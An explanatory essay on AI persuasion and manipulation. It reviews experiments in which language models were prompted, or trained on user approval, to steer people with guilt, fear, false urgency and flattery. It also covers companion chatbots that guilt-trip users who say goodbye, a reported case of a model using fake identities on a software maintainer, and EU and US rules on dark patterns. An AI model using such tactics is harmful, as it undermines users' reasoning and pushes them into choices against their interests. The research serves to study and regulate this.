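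A defence lawyer argues the side assigned to her, and nobody calls this manipulation, because everyone knows her role and a prosecutor answers her. She might still look manipulative by Gorin's definition, which concerns influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, but the court's procedure keeps the verdict tied to reasons. An AI that argues for an assigned side can be legitimate on the same terms, if it discloses the assignment and someone competent is likely to reply. Election campaigns usually meet the second condition, but online shops don't, because nobody is paid to argue against buying, for example, a laptop warranty.

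### More claims than anyone can check

The AI in the debating experiments made 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds. At two minutes per claim, a participant would need 74 minutes to check them all. Participants couldn't rely on their instincts either, because the share of false claims that a persuader made had almost no relationship to whether participants thought it had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

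One reply is that people can check a few claims instead of all of them, but this works poorly against a careful persuader. If 30% of the claims are false, someone who checks three at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one false claim, and can then distrust the rest. If 6% are false, about the rate when GPT-4o was told to be accurate while arguing for conspiracy theories, the chance falls to 17%. Checking claims also doesn't reveal true facts that the speaker left out.

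A better reply is to ask the persuader for less, such as its three strongest points and the strongest point against them, each with a source. When the AI wrote short messages at human speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters but was still as persuasive as they were. An assistant that responds to this request with another thirty facts makes the listener's judgement harder to use, even if every fact is true. On Hanna's definition, this could become manipulation if someone intended it and if sheer volume counts as a non-rational means.

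The information defence is also weaker when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the most effective mixture of strategies made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. People who learned more changed their attitudes more, but they were no more likely to act. So when an AI persuades someone to sign, the reasons she could later give for signing may not be what persuaded her.

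### One adviser for millions of people

Suppose a town has a thousand advisers, each wrong about 10% of questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. On any question, about nine hundred of them will be right, so people who compare answers can often find the mistakes. If everyone instead consults one AI that is also wrong 10% of the time, comparing answers doesn't reveal its mistakes, because everyone hears the same ones, argued equally well.

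Persuasive AI can also concentrate power. Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out that the advantage could go to whoever can afford the most persuasive system, or to the company that builds it and decides which positions it will argue for. A company could tilt a debate without lying, by letting its model argue competently for one party but much better for the other.

A defender of AI persuasion can answer that newspapers and broadcasters have long reached millions, and that one model is easier to audit than a million salespeople. Cheap advocacy could also help small charities that cannot afford canvassers. These are fair points, but a newspaper's rivals can read and answer what it prints, while a chatbot argues in private and may make a different case to each user. An audit can replace some of that public scrutiny only if outsiders can put the same question to the model from both sides and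 see how hard it argues.

### Is it reasonable to refuse to listen?

In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls a friend who complained that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that if an argument is valid, you should accept its conclusion even if you don't like it. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that this "would be a terrible idea". He thinks he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person, and if so, that person would be unwise to believe whatever he could prove to them.

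The Bayesian calculation supports him. Someone who ignores a convincing case from the brilliant speaker loses very little, because the case should only raise her confidence from 50% to 51%. If she believes it, she could lose her savings. Refusing to be convinced can be sensible when she doesn't know how good the other person is at arguing, though it may look stubborn.

But this policy would do serious harm if people applied it to every argument. A smoker who ignored every strong argument would also ignore his doctor, and people who believe a false conspiracy theory would have an excuse never to reconsider it. Some participants in the conspiracy experiments gave up a false belief after a good conversation, and people who followed this policy would lose that chance. Refusal makes most sense when the listener can't check the claims, the speaker gains from her agreement and a mistake would be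 hard to undo. She risks much less by changing her mind when none of these conditions holds.

A middle course is to listen but put off acting. A buyer can admit that she has no answer to the case for the warranty and still wait a day, look up the failure rate and ask someone who doesn't sell laptops. The assistant should accept "you argue better than I do, so I'll think about it" as a good reason to wait, and should stop arguing.

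## How often do language models manipulate, and does it work?

Most persuasion experiments measure how much people's opinions change, regardless of what changed them. To study manipulation, researchers also have to examine the methods a model uses, and manipulative methods can fail. For example, one assistant might use guilt, fear and an invented deadline and still fail to sell a laptop buyer a warranty, while another might sell her the warranty by setting out the figures.

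*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measures the methods of manipulation separately from their effects. It builds on a 2024 framework by El-Sayed and colleagues. In that framework, manipulation always does harm as a process because it undermines people's reasoning. It may also have a harmful outcome, if people end up with a belief or choice that is bad for them.

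It also matters whether anyone asked for the manipulation. A model that manipulates on request is mainly dangerous when its operator is dishonest, but one that manipulates without being asked could harm customers even if the business using it is honest.

### Manipulation on request

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had prompted to push one option using particular manipulative tactics. For a second group, the researchers gave the model the same hidden goal but did not mention the tactics, and they instructed it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read information cards instead.

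The researchers counted eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for them, and in 8.8% when the model had only the hidden goal. At the lower rate, a person who received five replies would have a 37% chance of encountering at least one tactic, if the tactics were spread at random across replies.

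*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) compared 13 models without human participants, using 1,000 scenarios on topics such as shopping, life plans and emotional support. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, then talked for four rounds with GPT-4o, which played the user. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on fifteen strategies, such as fabrication, faked authority and emotional blackmail.

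Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150 points. The other nine models scored significantly lower, including GPT-5.4, which is among the strongest of the 13 in general ability, so a capable model can still score low. In 13,000 conversations, the judge never found a model flatly denying facts or sticking to an error after it was exposed. The most common strategies were excessive empathy and flattery, pretending to share the user's goals, and posing as neutral.

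The last two are ways of hiding an aim, and the prompt forbade the models to mention theirs. High scores on these two may therefore partly reflect the models following the prompt.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Neither study gives a rate for an ordinary assistant with no hidden goal. The 8.8% figure comes closest, and it matches a realistic case, such as a shop telling its assistant to sell warranties without saying how. But it comes from one model discussing a handful of policies.

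Yue and colleagues also replaced the hidden goal with an instruction to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored 1.41 points lower on fostering dependence and 1.03 lower on emotional blackmail, but higher on vagueness, deception and feigned neutrality. Yue and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect more cautious wording, which is more plausible than the instruction making the model more deceptive. But if the judge scores caution as deceit, we can't use its scores to estimate how often ordinary assistants manipulate.

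Other evidence shows that models sometimes manipulate without being asked to, but it doesn't measure how often. Williams and colleagues produced this behavior by training a model on simulated users' approval, and Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities on a real software maintainer. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations measured rates of potential disempowerment, which need not involve manipulation.

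### Do people's choices change?

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 233 people. Each considered three invented situations involving either a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget and one with recurring fees. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

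Some participants had a neutral assistant that tried to serve their interests. Others had a manipulative assistant, whose prompt offered it 100 points for steering them to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third group had an assistant with the same incentives and a list of established manipulation tactics.

With the manipulative assistant, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of the purchase decisions, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. The article's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, but the gap is at least 25 points either way. In the emotional situations, the rates were 42.3% with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. These are large differences, although each of the six groups had only about 39 people. Everyone had a conversation, and only the assistant's aims and methods differed, so this is a better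 comparison than one with information cards would be.

Giving the manipulative assistant the list of tactics made almost no difference to people's decisions. With the list, it led people to the wrong choice in 59.6% of purchase decisions and 41.5% of emotional ones. The list did make people more suspicious in purchase decisions, where 28.9% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% without the list. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful.

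Sabour and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. Even without the list, the manipulative assistant's prompt also included the participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the weaknesses associated with them.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,035 people in Britain and the United States to discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with one of six versions of GPT-4o. Four versions had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benevolent, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The other two had neither. Some versions of each kind were also given the participant's profile. Before and after five to ten exchanges, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even at high risk.

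A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the harmful belief. Ratings changed by an average of about 16 points across all six groups, but this average counts changes in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden incentive, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation.

The Google DeepMind experiments also measured what people did, such as whether they signed a petition or gave up part of a small bonus for a trial of a supplement. The model worked best on investments, where it changed more people's preferences than the cards did and got more of them to stake bonus money. It was also more effective than the cards at changing views on policy and getting people to sign petitions. It did worst on health, where, without instructions to use tactics, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

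No group in these experiments talked to a neutral assistant, and the cards were one-sided too, so the results can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of discussing something with a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have contributed to the effect. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two, so tests on British or American users may not predict well what happens elsewhere.

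### Do more tactics mean more influence?

Asking Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics more than tripled the share of its replies that contained them, but did not make it measurably more effective on policy questions. It made the model more effective on only some of the other measures, such as strengthening people's preference for an investment and reversing their preference for a supplement.

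Some tactics may have been counterproductive. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt tended to change people less, while those in which it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings tended to change beliefs more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade the person. The researchers also checked many combinations of tactic and outcome without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

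This result, and the fact that the list of tactics in Sabour's experiment did not help, suggest that an assistant that steadily favours one option can have most of its influence without using any recognisable trick. That would fit the persuasion experiments, in which models persuaded people mainly by supplying information.

Shen and colleagues applied four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to all 1,035 conversations and compared the scores with how much each person's belief had changed. Eight of the nine scores showed no reliable relationship with belief change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. The methods may still be good at finding manipulative language, which they were mostly built to do.

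Asking language models directly how much a person's belief would change worked better, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.46. But the best model's predictions were still off by 14.3 points on average. Guessing that nobody would change would have been off by 15.7 points, the average change in the main experiment. Two of the four models did slightly worse than this guess when they were given only the conversation and the person's first rating. A company could not use these predictions to decide which conversations had harmed somebody.

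The *CogManip* results, an apparent exception, provide very little evidence about people. The simulated users resisted much less when the manipulation scores were high, but they had been prompted to waver with a probability of 30% to 60% whenever the assistant targeted a weakness. The same judge also scored both the manipulation and the resistance from one transcript.

### How does a reply get its label?

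All the rates depend on how replies are classified as manipulative, and with thousands of conversations, another language model usually does the classifying. Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge model against university experts on clear examples, and it was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human labellers only 57.3% of the time.

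When manipulation is uncommon, even a small error rate can distort the measured rate. Suppose a judge catches 94% of the replies that contain a tactic but also wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If the true rate were about 4%, the measured rate would be 8.8%. The same errors would have little effect at a higher rate, turning a true 28% into about 30%.

People are not much more reliable judges. Two trained labellers in Shen's project gave the same tactic label to 55% of the replies they both read. When they rated how manipulative 17 conversations were on a five-point scale, they gave the same score to six. They agreed on 13 of the 17 when rating how strongly the assistant had pursued its hidden incentive. It seems easier to judge how strongly an assistant is pursuing an incentive than how manipulative it is being.

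In *CogManip*, two people scored each of 1,680 conversations. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the AI judge's mostly fell between 20 and 40. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for these differences in how the scale was used, the human and AI scores had a correlation of 0.46. That leaves most of the variation in the human scores unexplained, though they call it strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

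Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of manipulation. The *CogManip* judge had instructions not to give a zero lightly and to treat even one superfluous sentence of empathy as possible manipulation. An assistant that said "That sounds stressful" to a buyer with money worries could therefore get a higher manipulation score. Someone who accepts Hanna's definition would object that the sentence does not make the buyer reason any worse.

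The eight tactics in the Google DeepMind study have a different gap. Suppose the shop's assistant says that the warranty costs 33 cents a day and leaves out the 5% failure rate. None of the eight tactics clearly covers this, so the reply would probably count as non-manipulative. If another assistant gives every figure and fairly describes a screen dying before a deadline, a judge might well record an appeal to fear, which would give this assistant a worse score than the more misleading one.

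### Showing people the tactics

An October 2026 experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether people resist manipulation better when it is pointed out to them. All 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot that used manipulative tactics in pursuit of a harmful hidden goal. For 238 of them, a warning appeared after the chatbot's third reply. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure. Clicking the tag highlighted the relevant words and explained the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

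People without these disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those who had them. The 15.3-point figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because the researchers offered participants topics on which their agreement and confidence were low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. But that applies to both groups, so it does not explain the 12-point difference between them.

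This effect is much stronger than experiments with labels that only identify a text as AI-generated would suggest. The disclosures gave people more useful information by identifying the chatbot's goal and the sentences meant to advance it. Participants may also have inferred what the researchers hoped to see, and some may have reported less change for that reason.

Many people did not push back even when they could see the tags, and about 40% of their messages simply continued the conversation. They disputed the chatbot's claims roughly six times as often as they challenged its motives. Those who went along more often also changed their beliefs more, though they may already have been easier to persuade.

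The main obstacle to using such a system is that the labels came from the manipulative chatbot itself. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic and incentive it was going to use, and the interface displayed that plan. A real shop's assistant would not disclose its plan, so a working product would have to label replies from the text alone. The researchers had first tried this, but two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more than chance would predict. Such a product would therefore make mistakes, and the experiment did not test what happens when the interface wrongly labels an honest assistant's reply as manipulative.

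### Role-play, small stakes and short follow-up

Sabour's participants were choosing for an imaginary person with an imaginary budget. People may be careless with imaginary money, which would lead the study to overstate the danger. They may also be more alert because they know they are in a study, which would lead it to understate the danger. The Google DeepMind experiments improved on this by letting participants give up bonuses they believed were real, but these were worth a few dollars at most. Someone who stakes a dollar on an unfamiliar fund after ten minutes of chat might not move their savings into it.

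The products and funds were also invented. This stopped participants from relying on what they already knew, and in the policy experiments they could not leave the browser window to check whether the charities existed. A real laptop buyer can look up reviews or ask a friend, so she may be harder to mislead, but she may also be tired, frightened or in debt. Sabour's team excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions, and Shen's avoided high-stakes harms. These were sound ethical decisions, but as a result the experiments provide less evidence about the people whom manipulation might harm most.

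None of the four experiments with people checked their beliefs again days or weeks later. In the experiments with debaters, most of the AI's effect faded within months, so much of the change in these four may fade too. Fading matters less for purchases, because a buyer who later changes her mind has already spent the money. The experiments also didn't follow anyone through months of conversations with the same companion chatbot, where small pressures might add up or users might learn to ignore them.

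In early 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* judged that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread. Its finding that AI text influences people as effectively as human writing now looks too cautious, given the experiments with debaters. The judgement about real-world use is hard to check because counting manipulation in ordinary use requires a way to recognise it from the conversation alone, which the October experiment lacked.

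## What are dark patterns in chatbots, and how are they regulated?

Regulators have more experience recognising manipulation in interface design than in conversation. In 2010 the designer Harry Brignull began a public catalogue of what he called dark patterns, interface designs that lead people to make choices they would not otherwise make and that benefit the service. One is hidden costs, such as when a shop advertises a laptop at 600 euros and adds a 25-euro handling fee on the last page, after the buyer has typed in her address. Another is hard cancellation, where a customer can join with one click but has to telephone during office hours to leave. A later addition is shaming people who refuse, for example by labelling the other button "No thanks, I don't care about my data".

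Such designs can be very effective. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered American adults a dubious data-protection plan with a monthly fee. When people could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted. A mild version labelled acceptance as recommended and added steps to refusing, and 25.8% accepted. An aggressive version also made people sit through warnings about identity theft before they could refuse, and 41.9% accepted. Tripling the fee made little difference to these rates. If the 11.3% reflects how many people wanted the plan, the design produced more than half of the acceptances in the mild version and nearly three quarters in the aggressive one.

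The aggressive version annoyed people, but the mild one caused no measurable backlash. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has good reason to choose mild dark patterns, which will not show up in complaints.

### From the screen to the conversation

An inspector can photograph a button worded to shame customers and be fairly sure that the next customer will see the same one, but a chatbot writes new replies in each conversation. When a customer asks to cancel a subscription, it can ask why and tailor its response, offering a discount if she is short of money or a new feature if she is bored. Cancelling may still take her twenty minutes, even if every reply is polite. Nobody at the company may have planned this, since training on users' approval can produce tactics that no designer chose.

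Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026) describes how companion chatbots hold people's attention without any pressure. They answer immediately at any hour and never end a conversation, so, as with endless scrolling, there is no natural stopping point. They also remember what users tell them. One woman told the companion app Replika about a friend's visit, and six weeks later it asked whether the friend had got home safely. Memory alone is hardly a trick, since a good friend might ask the same, but some users said that being remembered led them to reveal more than they had intended.

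*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models from five companies with 660 prompts, using other models to judge the replies. It has six categories:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, or trying to befriend the user
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear
- anthropomorphism, or claiming human feelings and experiences
- harmful generation, or producing dangerous content
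- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it

On average, the judges found the dark pattern being tested in 48% of replies, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. Replies from Meta's Llama 3 70B encouraged friendship with the user in 97% of the conversations that tested for it.

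The prompts were written to bring out the behaviour, for instance by having a user ask the chatbot to be a friend, so these rates do not describe everyday use. Some categories also fit the definition of a dark pattern poorly. A model that writes a scam email on request is dangerous, but it has not steered its user into anything, and a clumsy summary may benefit nobody. Brand bias and user retention fit much better.

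The models in DarkBench are now old, but later tests found similar results on friendliness. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) found that four models encouraged companionship far more often than they set boundaries. Yue and colleagues compared newer models that had hidden goals and found that these also often used excessive empathy and flattery.

### When the user says goodbye

Farewells are an unusually good place to look for manipulation because the user has just said she wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps. On five of them, the chatbot responded with an emotional tactic 37% of the time on average. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others aroused curiosity, for example by mentioning a selfie the chatbot wanted to show. A few ignored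 the goodbye or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which is meant to support wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so they are evidently not inevitable in companion apps.

The researchers then tested the tactics on American adults in controlled chats. After saying goodbye, people sent up to 14 times as many messages as they did when the chatbot just said goodbye back. Most people send hardly anything after a neutral farewell, so this may mean only a few extra messages. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some stayed to object.

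In a final experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to quit the app and more likely to speak badly of it. Needy and coercive messages provoked the strongest reactions. As with Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild designs, market pressure seems least likely to remove the gentler versions. A company that dropped the arm-grabbing message but kept the selfie message would lose fewer customers and still keep people chatting.

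### What the Digital Services Act leaves out

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A chatbot that guilt-trips users when they say goodbye could easily meet that description. But the law defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace, and a private conversation with a chatbot is not spread to anyone. Companion apps that let users publish their own characters may be platforms in part, but it is unclear how far Article 25 would then cover the conversations.

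Article 25 also excludes practices that the EU's directive on unfair trading or its data protection law already covers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the European Commission that existing law already deals with these harms, according to European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. That argument is reasonable for a false claim on a sales page, but much weaker when applied to Article 25 and a chatbot that sells nothing during the conversation.

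### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law with a wider reach, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It is not yet in force, and the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it. According to its explanatory memorandum, the regulation would replace the directive on unfair trading, keep its substance and apply directly in all 27 countries. Article 10 takes up the wording of Article 25 but would apply it to every trader with an online interface, not only platforms. It would ban interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Because this wording focuses on likely effects, regulators would not have to argue about whether an AI has intentions.

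In addition to this general ban, a blacklist sets out ten dark patterns that would be unlawful in all circumstances. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten from a draft that leaked two days before publication. The examples on the right are invented to show how a chatbot might use each pattern in words.

| Pattern in the leaked draft | A possible version in a chat |
|---|---|
| Making cancellation disproportionately harder than joining | The chatbot wants a new reason each time the customer says "cancel" |
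| Hiding prices or renewal terms | It offers a free month and leaves out the automatic renewal |
| Wrongly suggesting there is no alternative | "To finish your order, I need to add the warranty" |
| False or baseless claims about availability or popularity | "Almost everyone with this laptop takes it" |
| Repeated scarcity warnings during payment | It mentions low stock after every question |
| Preselecting extra products or quantities | It adds the warranty and waits for an objection |
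| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | "So you would rather risk losing your work?" |
| Constant pressure to change a choice already made | It asks again after each refusal |
| Confusing double negatives | "Shall I not leave the warranty out?" |
| Notifications that wrongly imply someone has made contact | "Someone is waiting for you" |

The list covers the assistant that keeps asking after the laptop buyer has refused. The invented midnight deadline is on the older list of banned practices, which the proposal adopts. The ten practices do not include leaving out the 5% failure rate, keeping quiet about the commission, or raising the offer when the buyer admits to money worries, so a regulator would have to use a general rule against these.

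The last row raises the question of whether someone has contacted a lonely user when a companion app sends him the message "I miss you". He knows the message came from a chatbot, so perhaps nobody has deceived him, but it works by making him feel as if a person were waiting for him.

His loneliness may not give him much protection either. The proposal recognises that circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make a person vulnerable, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes a condition that they be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Bereavement might well meet that condition, but ordinary loneliness probably would not, even though a companion app may hold more information about it than anyone else does.

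For widespread infringements across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would keep the power to impose fines in cross-border cases, with a maximum of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Traders would have 12 months to comply after the law enters into force. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, calls the general ban ambitious but thinks its value depends on whether authorities can enforce it.

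### An off switch for a companion

The proposal treats addictive design less strictly. It and the KIDS Act, a September 2026 proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Services would have to let adults switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that foreseeably do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), "certain AI interactions".

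The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen also argued that many adults like them, for example when a streak keeps them exercising or learning a language. The Green politician Kim van Sparrentak warned that the switches will become another "stupid cookie banner", which people click away on every visit (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that users opt in.

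The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category, arguing that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction and that a definition based on "excessive" use could include books and television. The second objection is serious, because a good novel also keeps people up too late. The farewell experiments suggest a narrower target. People who stayed after a manipulative goodbye had just said they wanted to leave. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed, but curiosity partly did. Novelists also use curiosity when they end chapters on cliffhangers, but the chatbots used it in response to a user's attempt to leave.

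An off switch also works better for autoplay than for conversation. A video service still shows videos with autoplay turned off, but a companion chatbot without warmth or memory is a different product. Guilt trips when a user says goodbye could be switched off separately, but it is hard to see a reason to include them at all. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), wants the law to make clear that offering a switch is no defence if the feature is still manipulative.

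One definition in the proposal could help with this, because it counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A companion chatbot that keeps someone talking could therefore distort an economic choice even if they buy nothing. Punto Informatico reports that the leaked draft also contained provisions on chatbots that simulate personal relationships.

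### Agents that shop for people

Articles 26 and 27 concern software that can make contracts on a consumer's behalf. Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that users would have to choose one of three levels of autonomy when they first use such an agent. They could confirm every contract, confirm only certain kinds (such as those above a set price), or let the agent buy without asking. Before asking for approval, an agent would have to give basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. The legal scholar Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission drew on, sees a duty to inform as a way to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents".

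An AI agent doesn't feel guilty and can read the renewal terms in a second, so it could protect its owner from many dark patterns. But a shop's chatbot might mislead the agent. Article 10 might not cover this, because it bans interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and an agent is not a consumer. However, the article also covers other material distortions of consumers' economic behaviour, so a court could find that it applies when a false stock warning to the agent distorts the owner's purchase. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough when AI agents are involved.

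### Cases and companion laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on dark patterns. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, relies mainly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices and on a law about online subscriptions. Its cases against Epic Games and Amazon both concerned screen designs, where investigators could count clicks. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million over designs that led players to buy things by accident. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over its Prime subscription, which the FTC said customers joined without meaning to and struggled to cancel. The Amazon settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime and bans one that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

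In September 2025 the FTC began an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement, how they design characters and how they test for harm to children. The agency was using its power to demand information for a study, and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

New York requires companion chatbots to tell users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues, that they are not human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar disclosure when a user could be misled. It also requires break reminders every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Both states require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and California lets people sue if a violation harms them.

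These laws address real dangers, but they would do little about the farewells. A user who stays ten minutes because the chatbot seems hurt already knows it is an AI, and the next reminder may be two hours away. An earlier version of the California bill came closer to addressing them by limiting unpredictable rewards that encourage engagement, but legislators removed those limits before the bill passed.

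### Can a list keep up with a model?

Lists of banned designs suit screens, because a designer has to build each trick and it stays in place. A language model can produce a new one in every conversation. If it is forbidden to repeat an offer, it might say it completely understands and only hopes the buyer won't regret declining. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained likewise switched to a subtler tactic once they filtered out harmful conversations.

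The Commission could extend the blacklist without amending the law, which is quicker than passing a new one but still far slower than a model can change its wording. Article 29 would also ban conduct that undermines compliance with the digital rules, so a company could not avoid them simply by moving a banned technique from a button into a chat.

The general ban in Article 10 is a better answer to the objection, because it applies to tactics that nobody has named. Some groups want general rules to go further. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability should count as a breach of a trader's professional duties. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposes that addictive design be presumed unfair when it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling, unless the company shows otherwise. A companion chatbot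 that never ends a conversation and reads its user's mood could meet both conditions.

General rules are harder to enforce, however. Domínguez de Olazábal says that existing law already forbids many dark patterns, but that making regulators prove unfairness case by case has not stopped them from spreading. An inspector may need only a transcript of the chatbot making the same request for the fifth time to apply the blacklist, but the general ban requires evidence of a message's likely effect on people, which a single conversation rarely provides.

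That evidence is fairly easy to get for farewells. An operator could give half its users a plain goodbye and the other half "I'll miss you", then count how many in each group stay after saying they want to leave. If the numbers are the same, the phrase is probably just friendly. If twice as many stay after "I'll miss you", the operator knows the phrase keeps people from leaving, and a regulator can ask why the operator kept using it.

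## What do older laws on undue influence and unfair trading cover?

The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal, but English courts have been cancelling gifts and contracts obtained by improper influence for more than two centuries, mainly under the doctrines of duress and undue influence. Consumer law in the EU and the United States can also forbid a sales practice before any customer complains. All these rules are older than today's chatbots, so lawyers have to work out how they apply to them.

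### Duress

Duress concerns threats. *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), a UK Supreme Court case, involved a travel agent that sold almost nothing but flights to and from Pakistan, a route only one airline flew. The agent believed the airline owed it commission. The airline, acting within its rights, cut the agent's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice to end their contract. To stay in business, the agent signed a new contract giving up its claim to the commission.

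Someone who wants to cancel a contract for economic duress must show that the threat or pressure was illegitimate, that it caused them to sign and that they had no reasonable alternative. The agent lost because the airline's pressure was not illegitimate. Even a threat to do something lawful can be illegitimate, for example when someone uses knowledge of another person's crime to extract a contract. But the court expected such cases to be rare in commercial negotiations.

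A companion chatbot that threatened to report a theft the user had confessed to unless he upgraded his subscription would probably meet this test. If an operator told a man that it would delete the companion he had talked to every night for a year unless he paid 50 euros a month, he might feel he had no choice. But companies are generally free to set their prices, so a court would probably not call the threat illegitimate.

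None of the seven versions of the warranty case is duress either. A shop that refused to ship a paid-for laptop unless the buyer added the warranty would come much closer, because it would be threatening to break its contract. Even then, a buyer who could easily get a refund and shop elsewhere might have a reasonable alternative.

### Undue influence

Undue influence also covers abuse of trust. The leading case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals together. Most involved wives who had offered their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts and later said their husbands had improperly influenced them. Some of the wives won, but Mrs Etridge lost.

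Lord Nicholls wrote that influence is undue when the consent it produces "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought a more precise definition was impossible, and Cohen takes a similar view of manipulation. Sometimes the influence is open pressure, which overlaps with duress. In other cases, someone trusted to look after another person's affairs puts their own interests first. This requires no threat and perhaps no persuasion, since people often agree to whatever a trusted adviser proposes.

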